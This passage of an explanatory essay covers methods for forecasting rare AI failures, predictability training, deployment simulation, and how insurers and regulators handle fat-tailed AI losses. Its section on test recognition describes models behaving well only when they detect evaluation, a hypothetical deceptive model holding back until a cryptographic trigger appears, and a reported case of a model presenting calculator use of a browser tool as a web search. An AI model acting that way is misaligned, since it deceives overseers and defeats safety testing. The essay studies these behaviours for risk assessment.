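Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, -ln(-ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. A straight line corresponds to an exponential tail, where the shape parameter ξ is zero. p can't exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit, so the forecast never gives an impossible probability. Cirillo and Taleb transformed death tolls, which also have an upper limit, for the same reason.

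To test the method, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how the worst of up to 90,000 would score. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from powers of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, while their method fits a line to the highest ones.

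| Quantity forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worst prompt produces a specific harmful sentence | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold (1,000 test prompts) | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful sentence in deployment (1,000 test prompts) | 20 times | 320 times |
| Chance that the worst prompt produces a misaligned multiple-choice answer | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

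For the worst prompt, 72 per cent of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. Since the typical error was a factor of 50, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts were more accurate when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, with 86 per cent falling within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline, so it tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

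The largest errors may matter less than they seem to, because they concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues looked for useful instructions in any wording, and the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5. Counting any wording is a more realistic measure of harm, though it still relies on finding a keyword in the answer.

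They think the method could "seamlessly extrapolate" to deployments too large to test, which seems too optimistic. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a day's worth of ChatGPT messages is more than a millionfold increase. They also drew the test prompts and the simulated deployment from the same source, and note that real attackers adapt.

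Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method can fail even without attackers who adapt. They applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured how likely each of eleven models was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for every model. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

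Such errors can occur when a rare type of prompt is missing from the test set. If 1 prompt in 300 is of an especially dangerous type, a test set of 44 prompts has an 86 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment with 900 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, its highest scores describe only the ordinary prompts, and no method of fitting the line can correct for that. This is another instance of the dragon-king problem.

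### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training tasks at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate. Engineers do something similar when they design a part to bend visibly before it breaks.

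They tried this on a language model told never to reveal a password, on a simulated agent that must reach a goal without stepping on traps, and on the toxic prompts. For comparison, the last column shows the results of simply training the model to take less risk.

| Setting | Test tasks | Simulated deployment | Cut in squared forecast error | Cut from ordinary risk training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
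| Password | 44 | 891 | about 60 times | less than 6 times |
| Traps | 96 | 1,920 | 14 times | 15 times |
| Toxic prompts | 250 | 2,050 | about 3 times | not reported for this version |

These figures are for squared errors, so the errors shrank by factors of about 8, 4 and 2. For the toxic prompts, the researchers used a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible. In the trap setting, ordinary risk training did as well as the new method at first. When the researchers also corrected both forecasts for their remaining bias, the new method gave a 52-fold improvement and ordinary risk training a 26-fold one.

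A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum's training includes a safeguard that discards any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a task's risk score. With the safeguard in place, training made leaks far less likely in the password game. When they removed it and kept the split fixed, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent.

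They also warn that a model could lower its risk score without becoming safer. The score covered only the first word of the answer, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later. They checked 8,064 longer answers from one of the larger models. The untrained version leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

This is encouraging for models of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest trained. But the training needs tasks on the scale of the deployment, including the rare types that cause the worst failures. The method can make the effects of those types predictable only if the developer already has examples of them. It seems most useful when a developer has to make many forecasts for similar tasks and can pay for one large training set at the start.

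### Estimating a failure without finding one

The Alignment Research Center wants to use a model's internal workings to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, without finding any input that causes one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an imagined AI engineering assistant that does something catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100 and they are independent, the chance of all 20 being active together is 10^(-40), which is too small to measure by sampling.

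The number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features are independent. If all 20 had a common cause and always appeared together, the chance would be 1 in 100. The proposal therefore needs a way to find out which parts of a network are related. According to the proposal, its simplest approach, which models one layer at a time, loses too much of that information, and its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested both kinds of method on small language models, and importance sampling did best there too.

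Testing doesn't always supply the missing data. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, searches for failing inputs often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. A tester can't distinguish that result from the zero that a safe model would produce. A method that uses the model's internal activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events, which may be the better mistake when an undetected failure could be catastrophic.

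The Alignment Research Center had a clearer success with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studied simple neural networks with random weights. Its method calculates how a statistical description of all possible inputs changes from layer to layer, instead of running individual inputs through the network. Using about as much computing as 5,695 plain samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30 per cent. At such low probabilities, plain sampling with the same amount of computing does worse than always guessing zero.

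However, these networks were untrained. Training creates the structure that makes a model useful or dangerous, and the new method can't yet handle that structure. According to the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, even matching the accuracy of sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. Modern language models have billions of parameters, so this approach probably won't produce usable risk estimates for them soon, although it is the only one discussed here that might reveal a failure nobody can trigger.

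### From bad answers to harm

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model gives bad answers doesn't measure how much harm they cause. A model that fails once per million messages and handles 2.5 billion messages a day would fail about 900,000 times a year. Suppose the harm from each failure follows a Pareto law above some minimum. With the same failure rate in tests, the worst failure of the year would typically cause about 1,000 times the minimum harm if the tail exponent α is 2, and about 900,000 times if α is 1.

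The severity of a failure depends mostly on factors outside the model, such as who receives an answer, what they do with it and how soon someone intervenes. Most instructions for a scam probably go unused, while one command from an agent with access to a bank's payment system could be extremely expensive. A judge's score for an answer, from 0 to 1, doesn't measure these factors.

An average rate also doesn't show whether the 900,000 failures are spread evenly over the year or cluster in a correlated loss, for example because a news event prompts millions of people to ask the same question in one afternoon.

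The failure rate is still useful. If a developer halves it and the distribution of severity stays the same, failures above any given size become half as frequent, whatever α is. Tests can therefore show that one version of a model is safer than another even when nobody can estimate how dangerous either is. This comparison becomes unreliable if the new version fails less often but more severely, or if customers give it more important work because it fails less often.

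### Failures nobody listed

A tester has to define failure before measuring its rate. Liu and colleagues examined what happens when the definition changes after the samples have been collected, by lowering the score at which a small model's stories counted as toxic. Using the same samples, the method of Angell and colleagues had an error of 3 per cent with the original definition and 58 per cent with the broadest. The error grew because the method samples from an altered model, which had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced milder ones. The error of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 14 per cent because its samples came from the original model.

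Someone has to notice a new kind of failure before the definition can be changed afterwards, and reading realistic conversations can help people notice. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* replays past conversations with a new model before its release to see how it responds. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that automated checks on such conversations would have caught an unexpected behavior in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search.

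Past conversations also give better estimates of everyday failure rates than prompts designed to be difficult. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, a simulation using past conversations predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for difficult prompts. The Daily Pac reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, though errors were occasionally about tenfold. It adds that the results were more mixed across all types of misbehaviour, where assuming that the old model's rate would continue also predicted well.

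These are good forecasts of fairly common problems over a short period. They assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which is less likely when the new model can do things the old one couldn't. A catastrophe might well come from a new use. Outsiders can't easily check the forecasts either, because privacy usually prevents developers from sharing real conversations with independent researchers, as OpenAI points out.

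### Models that recognise a test

More test runs don't help if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations, recognises 99.9 per cent of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. It will then misbehave in one test run in a million. Even if the testers measured that rate perfectly, they would underestimate the rate in real conversations by a factor of 1,000.

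Some models do seem able to distinguish tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. It scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This doesn't prove that the models act on the difference, and the classifier may have detected little more than writing style. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

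Counting such remarks isn't a reliable check, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes. More realistic tests should help more. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, models mentioned being tested about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Catastrophes are harder to simulate realistically, since testers can't give a model control of a real power grid to see what it does.

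The Alignment Research Center argues that very low failure rates could expose a deceptive model even if they don't predict its behaviour after release. A model that hides its intentions will occasionally mistake a test for real use, while a harmless model has almost no chance of carrying out a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. In the example above, one deliberate act of sabotage in a million test runs would be alarming, even though the rate in real use is much higher. Testers would only need to distinguish the test rate from practically zero, which is much easier than estimating it precisely.

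Testing can supply the missing data only if the tests sometimes fool the model and the judge recognises what the model did. A model could misbehave only after receiving a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. It would then behave perfectly in every test, and three million clean runs would provide no evidence about what it will do when the solution appears.

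## How insurers and regulators can act without a reliable tail estimate

An insurer that covers AI failures has to set a price even if no one can estimate the tail. For ordinary risks it relies on pooling, which spreads the large losses of a few policyholders over many and makes the average loss predictable. Pooling stops working when losses have an infinite mean.

### Why pooling can make things worse

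Suppose two companies each face one loss. The losses are independent, and each follows an exact Pareto law with a minimum of $1 million. The companies agree to split the total equally. The table shows the chance that a company has to pay more than a given amount.

| Amount | α = 2, alone | α = 2, sharing | α = 0.7, alone | α = 0.7, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 0.6% | 20% | 26% |
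| $100 million | 0.01% | 0.005% | 4% | 5% |

Once two companies split their losses equally, each pays more than $100 million only if their total exceeds $200 million, which usually takes a single loss of about that size. A loss that large is 1/2^α as likely as one of $100 million, but it can now come from either company. Sharing therefore multiplies each company's chance of paying more than $100 million by about 2/2^α, which is 0.5 when α is 2 and 1.23 when α is 0.7. With n companies the factor is n^(1-α), so in a pool of 100, each company's chance of such a bill falls to a hundredth of what it was when α is 2, but roughly quadruples when α is 0.7.

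Chen and colleagues prove that if independent losses follow the same infinite-mean Pareto law, sharing them raises the chance that a company's loss exceeds any given amount above the minimum, not only the very large ones. Any company that prefers smaller losses should then refuse to share, however much risk it tolerates. In their model of a market, companies with such losses may swap whole losses but never split them. Real losses have a ceiling, but a similar result holds when the ceiling is high enough, so pooling may still not help.

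The companies can still gain by passing losses to outsiders who have no such losses of their own and can tolerate more risk. This matters for the catastrophe schemes discussed below, because some share losses among AI developers and others bring in outside money.

### Policy limits and capital

Insurers protect themselves with a policy limit, the most they will pay on a policy. Capped losses have a finite mean, so if they are independent, the insurer's total becomes more predictable as it sells more policies. Gomes points out that the policyholder still bears any loss above the limit.

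A limit also makes the price less sensitive to the tail exponent. The table shows the average payout per loss for the same Pareto law, with a minimum loss of $1 million.

| Policy limit | Average payout if α = 1.2 | Average payout if α = 0.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $3.7 million | $8.4 million | 2.3 |
| $500 million | $4.6 million | $19 million | 4.2 |
| $5 billion | $5.1 million | $41 million | 8.0 |

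An insurer that can't tell whether the tail exponent is 0.7 or 1.2 might accept a 2.3-fold error and add a margin to the premium. Trout and colleagues report that standalone AI policies currently have limits of up to $50 million, and think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030. Not knowing the exponent would be a much more serious problem at those limits.

Policy limits don't help much against one defect that hits many clients. If 1,000 clients with limits of $50 million each depend on the same AI provider, the insurer could owe $50 billion at once. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that originate in the provider's model, at least for now, but such an exclusion is hard to enforce because it requires establishing whether the model or the client's own software caused the failure. That may mean rerunning the same requests on the model without the client's software, which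 is impossible without detailed logs.

Insurers also have to hold capital against bad years, typically enough to cover a loss expected once in 200 years. That loss is finite even when the mean loss is infinite, but it depends heavily on α. For the invented firm that had five losses above $10 million in ten years, it is $100 million if α is 2, about $460 million if α is 1.2, and $1 billion if α is 1.

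A regulator can set a default tail exponent. Chen and colleagues cite a Swiss solvency document that sets default exponents between 1 and 2 for most major damage losses, including exactly 1 for some aircraft insurance. The default may be wrong, but it stops each insurer from picking the value that requires the least capital, and it lets others see and criticise the choice. No comparable default seems to exist for AI.

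### Excluding AI from ordinary policies

An insurer's simplest response to a risk with an unknown tail is to refuse to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents, and a review in mid-2026 found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. That figure counts records rather than businesses, so it doesn't show how many firms have lost cover.

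The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, considers the insurers' retreat rational, because AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims and there is little loss history to model. Lyons's example is a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products. The standard exclusion may not apply to this case, since it covers AI that can create "content or responses", and a vision system may only accept or reject parts. Lyons expects many disputes of this kind.

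An exclusion protects the insurer's balance sheet but leaves the harm with the company that used the AI, its customers or the state. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that no admitted product (one sold under a state's normal licensing rules) replaces the lost cover. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries about the effect on businesses that want to use AI. Trout and colleagues see exclusions as a healthy correction of mispriced risk, but they also see no clear way for insurers to return to the market, because insurers learn nothing from the claims they exclude.

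### Who could cover a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but they treat scenarios above about $50 billion as practically uninsurable by private markets alone. Anthropic has warned investors in a securities filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

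*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading AI developers insure one another through a mutual, a non-profit insurer that they would own. The model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures American nuclear plants and helps the industry police itself. Dattani argues that developers with their own money at stake would enforce standards, review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Dattani also co-wrote the report by Trout and colleagues and works for the same company, which sells a safety standard for AI agents and could gain business from the proposal.

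The result on infinite-mean losses weakens the financial case for a mutual. If catastrophic losses have a tail exponent of 1 or less, sharing them among a few developers doesn't make any developer's largest bills rarer. The developers also use similar methods, so they might all make the same mistake. A mutual could still be worth having because its inspections and peer pressure would make accidents less frequent, whatever the exponent is.

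Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside investors, who put up a sum in advance and earn high interest on it, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Because they can't lose more than that sum, they need to know how likely the bond is to be triggered, but not how far a disaster might exceed the trigger. That probability is still uncertain. For the invented firm, the return period of a billion-dollar loss ranged from about 40 to 6,000 years within one standard error. On a $1 billion bond that pays out in full, the expected yearly loss would range from about $25 million down to $170,000.

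Trout and colleagues doubt that the price of such bonds would reveal the true probability, as some people hope, because AI companies know far more than investors do and someone would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond. They also note that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover, because the money has to be set aside in full.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the US, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI. The share of the risk left with taxpayers would depend on the tail exponent, α. Suppose each accident costs at least $100 million, costs follow a Pareto law, and payments are capped at $10 trillion. If the layers were the same size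 as for nuclear power, the government's share of the expected cost would be about 25 per cent if α is 1.2, 53 per cent if it is 1, and 88 per cent if it is 0.7.

Governments may end up paying for a huge disaster even if they never promised to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism, and builders and airlines couldn't get the cover their lenders required until governments stepped in. A government that promises help in advance can demand something in return, such as premiums or security measures. But the promise can encourage carelessness, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US programme for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has had this effect.

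### Writing the catastrophe down first

The terrorism programme also makes insurers estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and each insurer has to estimate its likely losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

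*Dark Speculation* describes how this could work. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, including how each might have been prevented or contained. Underwriters then work separately to give each story a probability and a distribution of losses. Decision-makers combine the results, and the cycle repeats. The separation is useful because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely.

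In the paper's mathematical model, catastrophes fall into three groups: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who uses only past events leaves out the last two groups. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group to the second, which makes the estimate more complete if the underwriters' numbers are reasonable. A detailed story can also reduce exaggerated fears by showing how many things would have to go wrong.

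The terrorism exercise supports only half of this proposal, because the Atlanta scenario covers the cost of the attack but not its probability. An insurer can estimate the cost by counting its clients in the area, but it has no similar way to estimate the probability. The underwriter needs the probability of the whole class of similar attacks, not of that exact bomb on that exact corner, and someone has to decide how wide that class is.

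The total also depends on scenarios that nobody has written. Suppose a team produces 20 scenarios, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $50 billion. Together they have an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A twenty-first scenario with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of $10 trillion would double that. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't eliminate this kind of ignorance.

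### Chains of causes and fixed rules

Breaking a catastrophe into steps may make its probability easier to judge. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper led by the research organisation SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend mapping each causal step from a hazard to the final harm, then estimating how likely and how harmful each path is. They criticise developers for stopping at tests of what a model can do, because a test score is only an input to a risk estimate.

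If an attack needs four independent steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, it succeeds 1 time in 10,000. If experts can say only that each step's chance is between 5 and 20 per cent, the attack's chance could be anywhere from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 625.

Dependence between the steps can matter even more. Suppose one attacker in ten is highly skilled and completes each step 90 per cent of the time, while the others manage each step 1 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still about 10 per cent, but the chance of completing all four is 6.6 per cent, more than 600 times the original answer. Touzet and colleagues therefore insist on modelling dependence explicitly, but experts have to guess the dependence too if nobody has carried out the attack.

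In one arrangement they describe, developers would build these models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and the estimate ranged from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 625, the outcome would depend on whether the developer had to show that the risk was below the limit or the regulator had to show that it was above.

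Regulators can avoid part of this problem with rules that don't use probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. A fixed rule might require a plant to survive the failure of any single pump, however unlikely that failure is. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee about the behaviour of a large AI model, because its developers don't fully understand how it works. It is easier to give guarantees about the model's surroundings. For example, a company can make sure that an agent has no access to the backups, whatever the model tries to do. Someone still has to judge which events to guard against, and the rules won't cover a disaster that nobody thought of.

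### Precaution for harms that multiply

In 2014 Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which anyone who wants to take an action that might cause severe harm on a global scale should first show with near-certainty that it is safe. The rule applies only to systemic harm from processes that multiply, such as a disease in which each case causes more cases. They argued that genetically modified crops qualify, because living things spread, and that nuclear power stations mostly don't, because their accidents stay local.

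Their main reason is that nobody recovers from ruin. A gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying everything may look acceptable once, but someone who takes it 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of being ruined. The average result over many gambles is a poor guide to whether to take them, because the first bad outcome ends the series.

Tetlock and colleagues object that the rule can't work without the probabilities it is supposed to replace. Almost any technology can feature in a story about global disaster, including the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Taleb and his co-authors agree that some fears are frivolous, but Tetlock and colleagues argue that deciding how implausible a story must be before dismissing it is a tacit judgement of probability. Without that judgement, they argue, anyone with a frightening enough story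 could veto a technology.

The rule depends first on the mechanism, which people can often study even when they can't estimate a tail. Researchers can test on a small scale whether a virus passes from one person to another, or whether a computer worm copies itself without help. Most technologies don't spread by themselves, so the rule doesn't give every frightened group a veto.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a black hole that swallowed the Earth would certainly grow, so the collider passes the test. Physicists dismissed the danger partly because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying planets or stars. That is a judgement about probability, but it rests on an enormous record and doesn't need to be precise. Tetlock and colleagues are therefore right that sorting the cases requires some judgement of probability, though Taleb's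 side can reply that a rough estimate is enough.

Banning a technology can also be dangerous. A ban on an AI system that designs proteins might prevent an engineered epidemic or delay the vaccine for a natural one. The harm from either epidemic can multiply, so a rule against risking such harm doesn't settle whether to ban the system. A government has to compare the probabilities of the two outcomes, and nobody knows either one well.

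### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 conclusion about climate change, known as the "dismal theorem", is even more extreme. Chen and colleagues mention it as a case in which ordinary cost–benefit analysis fails.

Weitzman started from the fact that nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Even if the distribution of possible outcomes had a thin tail, we would have to estimate its spread from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data produces a fat tail, just as averaging over uncertain exponents does.

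He combined this with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In a common version, a tenfold drop in consumption makes a dollar 100 times as valuable. The probabilities in the table are invented and fall with the cube of the number of tenfold drops.

| Consumption falls to at most | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance times value |
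|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 8,000 | 10,000 | 1.25 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 million | 37 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 64,000 | 100 million | 1,600 |

The last column keeps growing, because the value of a dollar rises a hundredfold at each step while the probability falls more and more slowly. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, however much finite data we collect, and society should apparently give up nearly everything today to protect against the worst outcomes.

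The most obvious objection is that losses have a limit. People can't lose more than everything, and they accept small risks of death every day, so they don't put an infinite value on avoiding even total loss. A limit makes the expected value finite, as Weitzman recognised, but that value may depend mostly on where the limit is. If consumption in the table can't fall below 1/100 of today's level, the expected value from these disasters is about 1.3. If it can fall to 1/10,000, the expected value is nearly 1,600.

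The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2009 that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and people's preferences near zero consumption. He also pointed out that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens. This second point is a good answer for a slow process such as warming, but it is weaker for a disaster that unfolds in days.

The theorem is also useless for setting priorities. If preventing a climate disaster, an asteroid impact and an epidemic are all worth an infinite amount, a government with a fixed budget can't choose between them. Despite these objections, the theorem is still a valid warning about cost–benefit analyses that leave out the tail. If changing the assumed worst case changes the result a thousandfold, that is the main assumption, and the analyst should state it on the first page.

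### What a tail estimate should report

Anyone who publishes a tail estimate should at least report the distribution family, the number of extreme observations, a range of exponents, and how far the estimate extends beyond the data. Here is how this might look for Henderson and colleagues' study of cyber catastrophes, which gave a return period of 206 years for an event 100 times the size of MOVEit.

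| Item | Cyber catastrophes |
|---|---|
| Family | Power law, though a lognormal fits about as well |
| Extreme observations | At most about 150 events, from 2020 to 2024 |
| Tail exponent | 0.62 to 0.86 (two standard errors, if all 150 events are above the threshold) |
| Extrapolation | 100 times the largest event in the data |
| Return period | About 70 to 220 years, if the rate and the exponent stay constant |

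The range in the last row covers only the uncertainty in the exponent. The rate of MOVEit-sized events is also uncertain, and the lognormal would give a longer return period. An insurer can see from the table that every exponent in the range implies an infinite mean, and that the estimate extrapolates from five years of claims to two centuries.

Chen and colleagues warn that the Hill estimator is sensitive to dependence in the data, so analysts should count causes rather than claims as observations. An analyst who cuts off the tail at a maximum loss should also report the result for at least one other cutoff.

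### Deciding with few data

A short record with no extreme events is consistent with both a high and a low annual probability, so it can't show that the danger is negligible or that it is intolerable. Either claim needs another argument, such as one about how the harm would spread or who could stop it.

A decision may not need the exact probability. A safeguard is worth buying if its yearly cost is less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the yearly chance of that loss. Suppose the invented firm can prevent its billion-dollar loss for $100,000 a year. This pays off at any return period below 10,000 years, which covers the whole range from 40 to 6,000 years. The firm should buy the safeguard even though its estimate is very imprecise, unless it has reason to think the true tail is much thinner than the fitted one. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year pays off only at return periods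 below 200 years. Because 200 years falls within the range, the data don't show whether that safeguard is worth buying.

A safeguard can also be worthwhile for society but not for the firm. If the firm owns only $200 million, it goes bankrupt before paying the full billion, so the $100,000 safeguard pays off for the firm only at return periods below 2,000 years. For society as a whole, the limit is still 10,000 years. The true return period could be anywhere from 40 to 6,000 years, but that whole range is below 10,000, so a regulator can require the safeguard without a more precise estimate.
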